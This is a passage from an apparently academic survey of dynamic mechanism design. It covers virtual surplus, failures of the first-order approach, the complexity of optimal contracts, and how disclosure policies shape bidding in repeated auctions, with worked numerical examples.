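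I₂ = − ( ∂F(θ₂ | θ₁) / ∂θ₁ ) / f(θ₂ | θ₁)

and, when each type depends only on the one before, the response for a later date is the product of such terms along the way.

If Iris's first value is slightly above θ₁, she can report θ₁ and then go on reporting the values she would have had if she had started there. She gets exactly what an honest buyer of type θ₁ gets, for the same money, but what she gets on day t is worth more to her in proportion to Iₜ. Her payoff V under any truthful contract must therefore satisfy the envelope formula

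V′(θ₁) = E[ Σ over t of δᵗ⁻¹ Iₜ qₜ | θ₁ ]

where qₜ is the quantity on day t. Pavan, Segal and Toikka prove this under conditions on payoffs and transition rules alone, so it also holds for contracts that change abruptly with the reports. Substituting it into the seller's profit gives the dynamic virtual surplus,

E Σ over t of δᵗ⁻¹ { [ θₜ − Iₜ (1 − F(θ₁)) / f(θ₁) ] qₜ − C(qₜ) }

where C is the cost of supply. The seller's profit is this sum minus the payoff of the lowest type. The term in square brackets is the virtual value for day t. It uses the distribution of the first type on every date, because Iris earns a rent only for what she knew when she signed. Bergemann and Välimäki explain in their survey that she and the company were equally uncertain about everything that came later.

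For Iris, the virtual value on day t is θₜ − (1 − θ₁) / 2ᵗ⁻¹, and the company sells whenever it is positive. If her first value is 0.4, her virtual value on day 1 is −0.2, so the company does not sell to her that day.

| Day | Company sells if her value is at least | Chance of a sale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 80% |
| 3 | 0.15 | 99% |

Because supply costs nothing, the efficient plan is to sell every day. Compared with that plan, the company sells this buyer nothing on the first day, a fifth less on the second and almost as much on the third.

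The company can carry out the second day's part by offering a menu on day one. Iris can buy the second day outright for 0.375, or pick any r up to 0.5 and pay r²/2 now for the right to buy it tomorrow at (1 − r)/2. If her first value is 0.4, her best choice is r = 0.4. She pays 0.08 for the right to buy at 0.30, which leaves her 0.08 better off on average, compared with 0.075 if she buys outright. A buyer whose first value is 0.2 pays 0.02 now and faces a price of 0.40 tomorrow. A buyer whose first value is 0.5 or more buys outright. Leaving discounting aside, the company earns 0.292 on average from the second day, compared with 0.272 if it waits and posts the best single price, about 0.41.

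Paying 0.08 now and 0.30 tomorrow if she uses the ticket is the same as buying it for 0.38 with a refund of 0.30 if she doesn't. Courty and Li wrote their contracts in this refund form. The company could split the money between the days differently, but it could not change the total. With one buyer, the quantities determine the total discounted payments for every sequence of values, up to a constant.

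### How long the distortions last

Pavan (2017), in *Dynamic Mechanism Design: Robustness and Endogenous Types*, shows that the thresholds fall because the impulse response falls, not because Iris's first value becomes a worse predictor of her later ones. Suppose each value equals the previous one plus noise that averages zero, without the halving. The correlation between the first value and later ones still declines over time, but an extra 0.01 on day one now adds 0.01 to every later value. The impulse response stays at 1, and a buyer whose first value is 0.4 faces a threshold of 0.6 every day. The amount of noise doesn't affect the thresholds. With no noise, her value never changes, and the company can do no better than to repeat its best one-day offer, as Baron and Besanko found.

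The pattern differs in Battaglini's model, where the buyer has two possible values. Suppose supplying q units costs q²/2, so the efficient quantity equals the buyer's value. The value is equally likely to be 3 or 4 on day one, and each later day it stays the same with probability 0.8. A buyer who reports 4 gets the efficient quantity from that day on, even if her value falls back to 3. A buyer who has reported 3 every day gets 2 units on day one, 2.25 on day two and 2.44 on day three, and the quantity keeps rising towards 3.

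The seller holds back units after a report of 3 only to make that report less attractive to a buyer whose value is 4. No buyer has a value above 4, so the seller gains nothing by holding back units after a report of 4.

The seller may even sell too much. In one of Courty and Li's cases, a traveller's first type determines how uncertain she is about the trip, but not her average value. A higher type lowers low values and raises high ones. The impulse response is therefore negative for low values, so the virtual value exceeds the true value, and the carrier may sell seats to people who value them at less than the carrier's cost.

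### Lies that single checks miss

The envelope formula follows from ruling out one kind of lie, in which the buyer slightly misreports her first type and then reports all later changes correctly. Every truthful contract satisfies the formula, but a contract that satisfies it may still reward other lies.

Some of these lies span several days. Suppose a keen buyer will value a good at 10 tomorrow and a casual buyer at 4. The seller asks the buyer today which kind she is, and tomorrow asks for her value. Buyers who said they were keen pay 9 for the good and those who said they were casual pay 3, but anyone whose second answer does not fit the first pays a fine of 100. An honest keen buyer gains 1. If she lies on only one of the two days, her answers don't fit and she pays the fine. If she claims to be casual today and to have a value of 4 tomorrow, she pays 3 and gains 7.

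The one-shot deviation principle, which shortened the proof for the dynamic pivot mechanism, requires honesty to be best on the second day for every value the buyer might have, including values that her first report ruled out. The fine violates this requirement, so it is not a counterexample to the principle. If a contract meets the requirement and a buyer's prospects depend only on her current type and her past reports, a buyer who has lied once has no reason to go on lying, so the designer only needs to check single lies. If her true past types also affect her prospects, she may do best to follow one lie with another, and the designer has to consider whole plans of lying.

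Ruling out small lies does not rule out a single large one. In a one-day sale of a single good, the simple test is that a higher report must never bring a smaller quantity. Over several days, today's report can affect the quantities on all later days, and a contract may be truthful even if a higher report lowers some of them. Pavan, Segal and Toikka replace the simple test with a condition on integrals.

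Let D(x; r) be the rate at which the payoff of a buyer of current type x rises with her type if she reports r today and is honest afterwards:

D(x; r) = E[ Σ over s ≥ t of δˢ⁻ᵗ I₍ₜ₎,ₛ qₛ(r) | x ]

Here t is today, I₍ₜ₎,ₛ is the response of the type on day s to today's type, and qₛ(r) is the quantity on day s after a report of r today. The quantities are truthful with suitable payments if and only if, on every day, after every history, and for every true type θ and report r,

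∫ from r to θ of [ D(x; x) − D(x; r) ] dx ≥ 0

If a buyer's true type is r, reporting honestly means reporting r, so the two payoffs are equal. As her true type x moves from r to θ, her payoff from honesty changes at the rate D(x; x) and her payoff from reporting r changes at the rate D(x; r). The integral of D(x; x) − D(x; r) from r to θ therefore equals what she would lose by reporting r when her type is θ.

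This condition is hard to check directly, so researchers usually look for something stronger and simpler:

- The strictest test requires that a higher report on any day never reduce the quantity on any day. It applies when sales do not affect how types evolve and a higher type today makes higher types tomorrow more likely.
- A weaker test allows some quantities to fall, as long as the sum of all quantities from today on, weighted by discounting and impulse responses, never falls for any sequence of later types.
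- A weaker test still requires only that this sum not fall on average.

Iris's contract passes the strictest test, because a higher first report lowers the threshold on every day and each later report affects only that day's sale. Pavan, Segal and Toikka derive revenue-maximising auctions for bidders who learn their values by winning, as Ann does with the machine. These auctions pass only the last test.

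### From a candidate to a contract

The usual procedure, which economists call the first-order approach, sets the difficult conditions aside and returns to them at the end:

1. Work out the impulse responses and write down the dynamic virtual surplus.
2. Find the quantities that maximise it. If sales do not affect later types or payoffs, this can be done separately for each day and history. Otherwise it is a planning problem like those in the earlier sections.
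3. Check that these quantities satisfy the integral condition, or one of the simpler tests.
4. Build the payments from the envelope formula, leave the lowest first type with a payoff of zero, and check that no other type would refuse to sign.

If the candidate passes, it is the seller's best available contract, and the seller cannot gain by adding lotteries. The candidate automatically passes the last check when buyers with higher types get more out of the same quantities and a higher type today makes higher types tomorrow more likely.

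The procedure requires only that buyers be willing to sign on day one. The seller can stop them from leaving later by taking a large deposit and returning it at the end. This does not work if the buyer cannot afford a deposit or the law forbids one. *Dynamic Reward Design* (2025) studies contracts in which the principal cannot demand payments from the agent, as is common in employment. The designer then cannot tell in advance when the agent would want to leave, and has to ensure that the agent is willing to stay after every history. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *On Incentive Compatibility in Dynamic Mechanism Design With Exit Option*, let the agent leave at any time, so the designer must consider lies combined with plans to quit. They add a payment that depends only on the date of departure and can be either a fee or a reward for leaving.

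*A Theory of Dynamic Mechanism Design with Endogenous Information and Hidden Actions* (2026) adds actions that the seller cannot see. In one of its examples, private information reduces the seller's profit only when actions are hidden. Suppose the company can let Iris use the software for one day or have her test it, but not both. Testing costs her 1 and is worth 3 to the company. If the company can see whether she does the work, it pays her 1 and makes 2, whether or not it knows her value for the software. If it cannot see the work, she will never do it, so the company sells her the software instead. If it knows her value, it charges that amount and makes 0.5 on average. If it doesn't, it posts a price of 0.5 and makes 0.25 on average, half as much.

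*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends the envelope formula and the integral condition to such cases. Its main application is a developer deciding how much autonomy to give an AI system. A candidate mechanism derived from the virtual surplus must then keep truth-telling optimal even when the agent can follow any false report with whatever action suits it best. In a version where each type is a fixed fraction of the last plus noise, the distortion due to private information shrinks at each date to that fraction of its previous value, as it did for Iris, but the distortion due to hidden actions need not shrink.

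### When the first-order approach fails

Pavan, Segal and Toikka acknowledge that the candidate is truthful only under fairly strict conditions, and give a simple example where it isn't. Suppose Iris's second value is the same as her first with probability 0.9, and otherwise a fresh draw between 0 and 1. Her first value affects her second only if it carries over, so the impulse response is 1 when the two are equal and 0 when they differ. If her first value is 0.4, then under the candidate contract she doesn't get the software on day two if her value is still exactly 0.4, but does at any other value. No payments can make this truthful. If her second value is 0.01, she must not want to claim 0.4, so getting the software can cost at most 0.01 more than going without it. But then, if her second value is 0.4, she would rather claim 0.01 and get the software.

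Battaglini and Lamba (2019), in *Optimal dynamic contracting*, show that failure is the normal case when there are more than two types and the future matters enough. Their three-type example is easiest to follow with numbers. Suppose a buyer's value is 5, 4 or 3, with probabilities of 10, 10 and 80 percent on day one. It stays the same on day two with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other values with probability 0.05. Supplying q units again costs q²/2, and there is no discounting. The first-order approach gives these quantities:

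| Value reported on day one | Units on day one | Units on day two if she then reports 3 | if she reports 4 | if she reports 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.06 | 5 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 2.76 | 4 | 5 |

A buyer who reports 3 and then 4 gets 4 units on day two, but one who reports 4 on both days gets only 3.06, which makes it attractive to start low. If a buyer's value is 5 on both days, her rent on day two equals the units she would have been sold that day had she reported 4, plus the units had she reported 3. That is 6.06 if she claimed 4 on day one and 6.76 if she claimed 3. Over the two days, a buyer who starts at 5 expects 10.70 if she is honest, the same if she claims 4 on day one, and 11.25 if she claims 3. No other single lie on day one brings a gain.

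The first-order approach misses this lie because it compares each type only with the one just below. Holding back units after reports of 3 and then 4 would not make claiming 3 less attractive to a buyer who starts at 4, because those units benefit only someone who reaches 5 on day two, and a buyer who starts at 4 is no more likely to get there than one who starts at 3. A buyer who starts at 5 is much more likely to be at 5 on day two, but the approach does not compare that buyer with one who starts at 3.

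The general result concerns types that change at random moments and are reported to the seller at regular intervals. For almost every such process with more than two types, the candidate violates the strictest monotonicity test once the intervals are short enough. Battaglini and Lamba compare buyers whose value moves to a neighbouring type and back with buyers whose value never changes. Suppose the top type is 5 and the two types below it are 4 and 3. As the intervals shrink, the distortion after reports of 4, 3, 4, divided by the distortion after 4, 4, 4, approaches a number D that depends only on the transition rule. The distortion after 3, 4, 3, divided by the distortion after 3, 3, 3, approaches the same number. If D is below 1, the buyer who reported 4, 3, 4 gets more than the one who reported 4 throughout, although one of her reports was lower. If D is above 1, the buyer who reported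 3, 4, 3 gets less than the one who reported 3 throughout, although one of her reports was higher. Only a D of exactly 1 avoids both problems, and a tiny change in the probabilities would move it away from 1.

A mechanism can fail this test without making lying profitable, since the weaker tests allow some quantities to fall. But lying becomes profitable once future payoffs are large enough compared with today's, as happens when the seller and buyer interact often, the relationship lasts, and types change slowly.

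The solved examples in the literature avoid the problem because their types are independent from day to day, never change, take only two values, or change by adding noise that does not depend on the current type, as Iris's type does. In these cases the candidate passes the strictest test. The result therefore casts doubt on applied work, for example on taxes and insurance, that uses the first-order approach for more general processes and checks only a sample of the remaining conditions numerically.

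Battaglini and Lamba suggest using only what they call monotonic contracts, which pass the strictest test by design. In the example, the seller can make the contract monotonic by giving the same day-two quantity to buyers who reported 4 and then 4 and to those who reported 3 and then 4. The best common quantity is 3.35 units. No buyer then gains by lying, and the seller's expected profit is 0.012 below the 9.99 that the first-order candidate would have earned if buyers had been honest. No truthful contract can earn more than 9.99, so the monotonic contract's profit is within about an eighth of a percent of the best possible.

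In general, the average profit per date from the best monotonic contract approaches the highest possible average as the buyer becomes very patient or her type very persistent. The first-order approach fails in these conditions. Battaglini and Lamba's numerical results suggest that the loss is also small in intermediate cases. The exact optimum is known for few other cases. For two dates and three types, Battaglini and Lamba find that the optimum treats some different histories alike, as the simple contract does.

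Other responses do not solve for the optimum. Daniel Garrett and Alessandro Pavan start from an unknown optimal contract and identify small changes that would keep it truthful. Because the contract is optimal, none of these changes can raise profit, so they can draw conclusions about how average distortions evolve without using the first-order approach. Zhang and Zhu solve the simplified problem and then bound how far the solution can depart from truthfulness. No general condition on payoffs and transition rules is known under which ruling out small lies also rules out large ones, and Novikov calls this the main open question about revenue in dynamic design.

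### How hard the best contract is to compute

When there are finitely many types, a designer could have a computer search for the best contract instead of deriving it from theory. *On the Complexity of Dynamic Mechanism Design* (Papadimitriou, Pierrakos and colleagues, 2014) studies the simplest case, in which a seller offers a single buyer one phone today and a second in three years. The buyer knows what today's phone is worth to her but has only probabilities for the later one, and the seller knows the joint distribution of the two values. The buyer must never pay more than a phone is worth to her, so the seller cannot charge in advance for the second phone as the software company did.

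Even with this restriction, selling the phones separately is not always best. Suppose the first phone is worth 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, and so on up to 1,024 with probability 1/1,024, and otherwise nothing. Any single price earns less than 2 on average. The second phone's value follows the same pattern up to much higher values and averages 1,024, but any single price for it also earns less than 2 on average.

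The seller can instead charge the buyer whatever value she reports for the first phone, and give her the second one free with probability equal to that value divided by 1,024. If she reports one unit more, she pays 1 more and the expected value of what she gets later rises by 1, so she has no reason to lie. The seller earns 10 on average instead of less than 4. The example depends on unrealistically large values for the second phone, up to 2 to the power of 1,024, and the possible gain grows slowly as the largest value increases.

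If the seller may use such lotteries, finding the best contract is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Papadimitriou and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of buyers, the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of types and dates. Buyers can spread their lies over several days, and the number of such plans grows exponentially, so the researchers build the buyer's own planning problem into the program.

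Without lotteries, a best contract has a simple form in which the buyer reports her value today and the seller names two prices, one for each phone. Finding the best pairs of prices is still strongly NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time in every case unless P = NP, the unproved claim that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

The difficulty comes from how the pairs interact. A low price today has to come with a high price later, or everyone will claim the type that gets it. Whether a buyer of one type prefers another type's pair depends on what she expects her later value to be. Papadimitriou and colleagues use this to encode the known hard problem of finding the largest group of points in a network with no two directly linked. Each point becomes a type with two plausible pairs of prices, one more profitable than the other. They choose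 the probabilities so that if two linked types both get the more profitable pair, one of them will lie. The best contract therefore identifies the largest group.

The problem becomes easy if the two values are independent or if the first has only a few possible levels. If today's prices are fixed, an algorithm can quickly find later prices that bring in revenue as close to the maximum as the seller wants. Papadimitriou and colleagues leave open whether a fast algorithm could always guarantee some fixed share of the maximum revenue.

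The same divide appears in one-shot problems. In *Open problem*, a note first written in 2015, Conitzer (2026) writes that lotteries would be unacceptable in many real applications, but finding the best rule without them is often NP-hard, even when only one person reports a type.

Allowing lotteries makes the problem easy relative to the number of types, but that number grows exponentially with the number of items for sale. *Optimal Multi-Item Auctions with I.I.D. Values* (2026) studies the sale of many items at once to buyers who know all their values from the start. Even with one buyer whose values for the items are independent and follow the same distribution, computing the maximum revenue exactly is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions to any problem whose solutions are quick to check. If each value can take only two levels, the best auction can be described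 explicitly for any number of buyers and items, and it needs no lotteries.

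## Deciding what participants see between rounds

The software company and Iris deal only with each other, so nobody else learns what she reports. Most repeated auctions have several bidders, and the seller must choose a disclosure policy, which sets how much bidders see of each other's bids.

### Bidding low in front of a rival

Jana and Karl compete for the same kind of good on each of two days. Each day, the seller runs a first-price auction, in which the higher bidder wins and pays their own bid. A coin toss breaks ties. Each bidder values the good at either 10 or 4, with equal odds, and their value is the same on both days. Each knows only their own value. A bidder whose value is 4 always bids 4. The seller publishes both bids after day one.

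Suppose a bidder whose value is 10 always bids more than 4 on day one. The published bids then reveal both bidders' values. If both values are 10, Jana and Karl bid 10 on day two and neither makes a profit. If only Jana's is 10, she bids slightly more than 4 on day two and gains about 6.

Now suppose Jana's value is 10. If she bids a fraction more than 4 on day one, she wins only if Karl's value is 4, so she expects a profit of 3 that day and another 3 the next. Higher bids win more often but cost more, and in equilibrium they do no better. If she bids exactly 4, she ties with Karl when his value is 4 and wins only on a coin toss, so her expected profit on day one falls to 1.5. But Karl now thinks her value is 4, so on day two he bids 4 or, if his own value is 10, a fraction more. She can beat either bid and gain about 6, for a total of about 7.5 instead of 6.

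So bidders who value the good at 10 will at least sometimes bid only 4 on day one, and the good may go to someone who values it at 4. Pretending to have a low value is no longer worthwhile when the chance that Karl's value is 10 is a third or less, because he would probably have bid low on day two anyway.

Publishing the bids is harmful here because a first-price bidder bases her bid on what she expects her rival to bid. If the seller ran a second-price auction on day two, Karl would bid his value whatever he believed about Jana, so she would gain nothing by misleading him.

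Armando Ortega Reichert analysed this incentive in his 1968 doctoral thesis. In his model, two bidders compete for two objects, one after the other, and each bidder's first bid is a clue to how much she will value the second object. Both bid less for the first object than they would if it were the only one for sale.

Bidders shade for a different reason in the sequential auctions that Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber studied in the early 1980s. Each bidder wants only one unit, so the winner leaves and has no later rival to mislead. Suppose three bidders, with values spread evenly between 0 and 10, compete for two units in two first-price auctions. The seller announces the first price. If only one unit were for sale, each would bid two thirds of her value. With two units, each bids only one third in the first auction, because a loser gets another chance. In the second auction, the remaining two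 bid half their values. The average price is 2.5 in each auction.

### Three disclosure policies for a repeated auction

*Should First-Price Auctions Be Transparent?* (Bergemann and Hörner, 2018) compares disclosure policies for a first-price auction that the same bidders repeat forever. Each bidder has one of two possible values, which is known only to her and never changes. Depending on the policy, bidders see every bid, only the winning bid, or only whether they won. The detailed results are in an earlier version, *Should Auctions Be Transparent?* (Bergemann and Hörner, 2010).

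Patient bidders could collude under any of these policies, for example by taking turns to win. Bergemann and Hörner set such schemes aside and consider only equilibria in which a bidder's behaviour depends solely on her beliefs. They also assume that bidders with the low value always bid that value, and that two bidders who know they both have the high value bid the price up to it.

When the seller publishes every bid, bidders reveal their values only if high values are rare. With N bidders and a discount factor of δ, the chance q that a bidder's value is high must be at most 1/(1 + Nδ). For very patient bidders, this limit is about a third with two bidders, as it was for Jana and Karl, and about 9 percent with ten. If q is large enough, there is an equilibrium in which everyone bids the low value in every round and chance decides who wins. For very patient bidders, q must exceed 1 − N^(−1/(N−1)),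 which is 50 percent with two bidders and about 23 percent with ten. Between these two limits, bidders with high values bid low some of the time.

Suppose there are ten very patient bidders, each of whom has a value of 10 with probability q = 30 percent and a value of 4 otherwise. If they all bid 4, a bidder with a value of 10 gains 6 in one round out of ten, or 0.6 a round. If she bids more, she wins that round but reveals that her value is high. From then on, she profits only if all nine others have low values. The chance of that is 4 percent, so her expected profit is about 0.24 a round, and she does better to bid 4. The seller collects 4 a round, compared with about 9.10 on average from a single auction. The good often goes to someone who values it at 4, although there is a 97 percent chance that at least one bidder values it at 10.

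This low-price equilibrium also exists when the seller publishes only the winning bid, because a bidder who deviates by bidding higher wins, so everyone sees her bid. But there is always a second equilibrium, in which bidders with high values outbid the others from the first round. Theory does not determine which equilibrium will occur.

If the bidders learn only whether they have won, the low-price equilibrium is impossible. Suppose that they all bid 4. A bidder with a value of 10 can bid a fraction more and win every round, and her rivals put their losses down to the draw. Bergemann and Hörner construct an equilibrium for this case in which the good always goes to a bidder with the highest value. With two bidders and the values and odds of Jana and Karl's auction, it works as follows:

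- In the first round, bidders who value the good at 10 choose at random among bids above 4.
- From the second round on, a loser with a value of 10 makes the same bid in every round, somewhere between 4 and 7.
- The winner gradually lowers her bids to find out how cheaply she can win.
- If she loses, both bidders know that the other's value is 10, and they bid 10 from then on.

The loser has no reason to raise his bid, because the winner is coming down towards it.

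| Bidders see | Equilibrium when high values are common and bidders are patient | Does the good go to the highest value? |
|---|---|---|
| Every bid | Everyone bids the low value | Not always |
| The winning bid | Everyone bids the low value, or high values win from the start | Depends on the equilibrium |
| Only their own result | High values win from the start | Yes |

Secrecy can also reduce the seller's revenue. When bidders cannot see the losing bids, they bid less in the first round than they would in a one-time auction, because winning with a low bid teaches them more about their rivals. If high-value bidders do reveal themselves, the seller therefore earns the most by publishing everything. This advantage disappears as bidders become very patient, but the loss from the low-price equilibrium does not.

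Bergemann and Hörner could not rule out other equilibria when bidders see only their own results. They also expect that some disclosure would be useful if the good's value had a component common to all bidders, since published bids would then help each bidder estimate it.

### Passing information to the next seller

Sometimes the observer is not a rival bidder but the next firm that the participant will deal with. Calzolari and Pavan (2006), in *On the Optimality of Privacy in Sequential Contracting*, ask what a seller should tell that firm about its customers. They prove that it should say nothing, however much the other firm would pay, if three conditions hold:

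- The seller has no stake of its own in the later sale.
- Buyers who value its product more also tend to value the later product more.
- The value of the later product does not depend on what the buyer bought before.

Suppose travellers first decide whether to book a hotel room and then whether to take a tour with a separate company. Keen travellers value the room at 10 and the tour at 6, and casual travellers value them at 7 and 4. Four travellers in five are keen. The hotel earns most by charging 10 and selling only to keen travellers, an average of 8 per traveller. A tour company that knows nothing about individual travellers charges 6 and earns an average of 4.8.

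If the hotel reveals who booked, the tour company charges those travellers 6 and everyone else 4. A keen traveller can now save 2 on the tour by not booking a room, so the hotel has to cut its price to 8 and earns 1.6 less per traveller. The tour company earns 5.6 per traveller, a gain of 0.8. Even if it paid that whole gain to the hotel, the hotel would be worse off.

The result does not depend on the particular numbers. Let p be the share of keen travellers, and let H and L be the high and low values of the tour. Disclosure costs the hotel p(H − L). If pH is greater than L, an uninformed tour company would charge the high price. Disclosure then brings the company an extra (1 − p)L, which is less than the hotel's cost because pH is greater than L. If the company would charge the low price anyway, disclosure brings it an extra p(H − L), so the hotel can at best break even.

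Calzolari and Pavan show that disclosure can be profitable when any of the conditions fails. Suppose the tour ends at the hotel's restaurant, where each guest is worth 10 to the hotel. Revealing the bookings adds the last fifth of travellers to the tour, which brings the hotel 2 on average, more than the 1.6 it loses on rooms. The tour company earns more, keen travellers pay 2 less for their rooms, and the other travellers are no worse off. With complementary products, such as an operating system and the software that runs on it, the first seller may want to reveal who bought so that the second offers those customers a discount.

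All this assumes the hotel can commit to its policy. If travellers suspect it will secretly sell its list of bookings, they will behave as if it had announced the sale.

### Disclosing only what the winner cannot influence

The hotel has to disclose either everything or nothing about a booking, but a designer can also choose what kind of information to release. *Mechanism Design with Aftermarkets* (Dworczak, 2020) studies a seller who allocates one good and then makes a public announcement. The winner then deals with outsiders, for example by reselling the good or by using a patent to compete with an established firm.

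Suppose a seller offers a painting to a buyer who values it at 8 or 4, with equal odds. Half the time, a collector who values it at 10 then makes the buyer a single offer. The collector offers 8 if she thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that the buyer's value is 8, and 4 otherwise.

If the seller publishes the buyer's reported value, a buyer whose value is 4 has a strong reason to report 8. The collector, who turns up half the time, would then offer him 8, which raises the painting's average worth to him from 4 to 6. A buyer whose value is 8 gains nothing from the collector, so he won't pay extra to have his value published correctly. No payments can keep both types of buyer honest if both are sure to get the painting. To keep them honest, the seller has to refuse a buyer who reports 4 with a probability of at least 50 percent. If the collector turned up 60 percent of the time,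 that minimum would rise to 60 percent.

A cutoff mechanism avoids this problem. The seller draws a threshold, sells only to a buyer who reports at least that value, and bases any announcement on the threshold alone, so the buyer cannot change the announcement by changing his report. In the example, the seller could toss a coin between thresholds of 4 and 8 and announce the result. If the painting sells at a threshold of 8, the collector knows that the buyer values it at 8. If it sells at a threshold of 4, she learns nothing about his value.

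In an auction, the threshold is the highest rival bid. In the first section, Carla won the painting with a bid of 9 against bids of 7 and 4. If the seller had published the price of 7, outsiders would have learned that she valued the painting at 7 or more, and she could have changed that price only by bidding low enough to lose. A second-price auction that publishes the price is therefore a cutoff mechanism, but a first-price auction that does so is not, because the price is the winner's own bid.

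Dworczak proves that a mechanism can be made truthful with suitable payments, for every distribution of types and every aftermarket in which higher types value winning at least as much as lower ones, if and only if it is a cutoff mechanism. The proof treats the painting with each possible announcement as a separate good. For every announcement s, and whatever the others report, the probability

π(s | θ) × x(θ)

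must not fall as θ rises. Here x(θ) is the chance that a participant of type θ wins, and π(s | θ) is the chance of announcement s if she does. Publishing the buyer's value fails this test, because a buyer who raises his report from 4 to 8 no longer has any chance of getting the painting with the announcement "4".

With a single buyer, the best cutoff mechanism announces nothing, whatever the designer's aim. The designer can choose any lottery over thresholds, and so can give outsiders the most useful belief without an announcement. With several bidders, the bids determine the thresholds, and publishing the price can help.

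Cutoff mechanisms are safe but not always the best choice. Disclosure is difficult with resale because buyers with low values gain most from seeming to have high ones. When the winner will compete with an established firm, the opposite can be true. The established firm produces less if it believes its new rival has low costs, and a rival whose costs really are low gains most from this because it sells more. Zhang (2015), in *Optimal Mechanism Design with Aftermarket Interactions*, finds that a revenue-maximizing seller in such a market fully reveals the winner's cost.

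The theory also assumes that the winner later deals only with outsiders. If the same bidders meet again, the loser who chose the published second-highest bid will be among them. Dworczak notes that such cases are much more complicated, because bidders then care about what they learn as well as what they reveal.

### What a fixed rule reveals about the designer's information

Designers also know things that participants do not. An advertising platform knows how often people click on each advertisement, and a lender knows the state of the credit market. If a designer's decisions depend on this knowledge, repeat participants can infer it from those decisions. Doval and Smolin (2026) study what such a designer can still achieve in *Calibrated Mechanism Design*.

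In the main example, demand is equally likely to be high or low, and only the seller knows which. The buyer values the good at either 1 or 1/2. Her value is 1 with probability 2/3 if demand is high and 1/3 if it is low. The seller charges 3/2 when demand is high and nothing when it is low, and the buyer has to agree before she learns which price applies.

A buyer with a value of 1 thinks there is a 2/3 chance that demand is high, so she expects to pay 1. A buyer with a value of 1/2 thinks the chance is 1/3, so she expects to pay 1/2. Each expects to pay her full value, so she is just willing to agree, and the seller collects the entire value, 0.75 on average. Like the bets Crémer and McLean proposed, the scheme works because buyers with different values assess the odds differently.

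Now suppose the seller uses the same rule every day and demand never changes. After one day, the buyer knows the state of demand. If she paid nothing, she comes back every day for a free good, and if she paid 3/2, she never comes back. The seller collects 0.75 on average on the first day and nothing afterwards.

Doval and Smolin call a mechanism calibrated if participants are still willing to take part and report honestly once they know the rule they face, which is the probability of each outcome for each report they could make. In the example, the best calibrated mechanism charges 1/2 when demand is low and 1 when it is high. A buyer who has worked out the price has no reason to lie, and she buys whenever the good is worth the price to her.

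| Pricing | Average revenue on the first day | Average revenue on later days |
|---|---|---|
| Free if demand is low, 3/2 if high | 0.75 | 0 |
| 1/2 if demand is low, 1 if high | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| The same price (1/2 or 1) in both cases | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Knowing the state of demand still helps the seller set a better price, but the seller no longer gains from the buyer's ignorance.

Doval and Smolin prove that, with a single participant, calibrated mechanisms achieve exactly the same outcomes as a simpler procedure in which the designer first discloses some information about the state and then commits to a rule that depends only on the participant's report. The two are equivalent because the participant gets the disclosed information by learning which rule she faces, and she then learns nothing more from the outcomes.

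This makes the best mechanism much easier to find. The designer works out the highest payoff it could get for each belief about the state, and then the best way to split its starting belief into several beliefs that average back to it. In the example, if the chance of high demand is μ, the seller's best revenue is

W(μ) = max { 1/2, (1 + μ)/3 }

When μ = 1/2, the seller gets 1/2 if it discloses nothing. If it reveals the state, it gets W(0) = 1/2 half the time and W(1) = 2/3 the other half, an average of about 0.58.

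When values are private, full disclosure is at least as good for the designer as any alternative, even with several participants. The state may then be informative about participants' likely values or affect the designer's costs, but it does not change what the outcomes are worth to participants. Hiding the state therefore does not make it any easier to get them to report truthfully, so the designer can do no better than to choose, in each state, the rule that would be best if everyone knew the state.

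Partial disclosure can be better when the state affects what the good is worth. In another of Doval and Smolin's examples, a good is of kind L or kind R, with equal odds, and only the seller knows which. Buyers are of three equally likely types.

| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of kind L | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Value of kind R | 2 | 2 | 1 |

If buyers know the good's kind, the best price is 2, two of the three types buy, and the seller earns 1.33. If they know nothing, types 2 and 3 expect a value of 2 and type 1 expects 1.5, so the seller charges 1.5 and sells to everyone. The seller does better still by telling buyers half the time when the good is of kind L. When it says nothing, buyers think there is a 2/3 chance of kind R. Types 1 and 3 then expect a value of 1.67, and the seller can sell to all three types at that price. Its average revenue is 1.58, compared with the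 1.67 it could earn if buyers never learned anything from their outcomes.

Doval and Smolin test their definition of calibrated mechanisms in a repeated setting, where an infinitely patient participant faces the same mechanism forever. The state stays fixed, and her type changes at random from round to round. In the long run, the designer can achieve exactly the outcomes of the calibrated mechanisms. Varying the rule with the history of play also lets the designer punish a participant whose reports do not occur in the expected proportions, but it does not help the designer hide the state. If the participant can pay money, varying the rule does not let the designer achieve any additional outcomes.

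The results are less complete when there are several participants. Each learns only how her own reports affect her own outcomes, and a mechanism that first discloses information privately to each participant can sometimes achieve more than a calibrated one. The results also depend on the state being fixed. If demand were drawn anew each day, yesterday's price would not help predict today's, and the seller could keep charging either 0 or 3/2.

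### Secrecy, inference and checking the designer

Telling participants less prevents some of the lies that depend on knowing what others have reported, and ten bidders cannot hold the price at 4 if they cannot see who has bid more. But participants have to know what they received and paid, which can reveal a lot. In Athey and Segal's trade, the quantity delivered revealed the seller's cost. The designer could prevent this only by making the quantity depend less on the cost, which would lose some of the gains from trade.

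Secrecy also makes it harder to catch a dishonest designer. Bergemann and Hörner point out that an auctioneer who reveals only who won could give the good to a lower bidder in one round so that the higher bidder raises her bid in the next. This could work on naive bidders, but it is less clear that it would work on those who understand the auctioneer's incentives. Secret bids also make it easier for a bidder to bribe the auctioneer. In a second-price auction, the seller could tell Carla that the next-highest bid was 8.90 instead of 7. If she expects this, she will treat the auction as a first-price one and bid less than her value.

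Publishing only the winning bid is a possible compromise. Anyone who bid more than the published figure and lost knows the auctioneer cheated. The equilibrium in which high values win still exists, but so does the low-price one. The designer could also show all the bids to an outside auditor but not to the bidders. Calzolari and Pavan mention firms that certify online sellers' privacy policies, helping customers trust promises they cannot check themselves.

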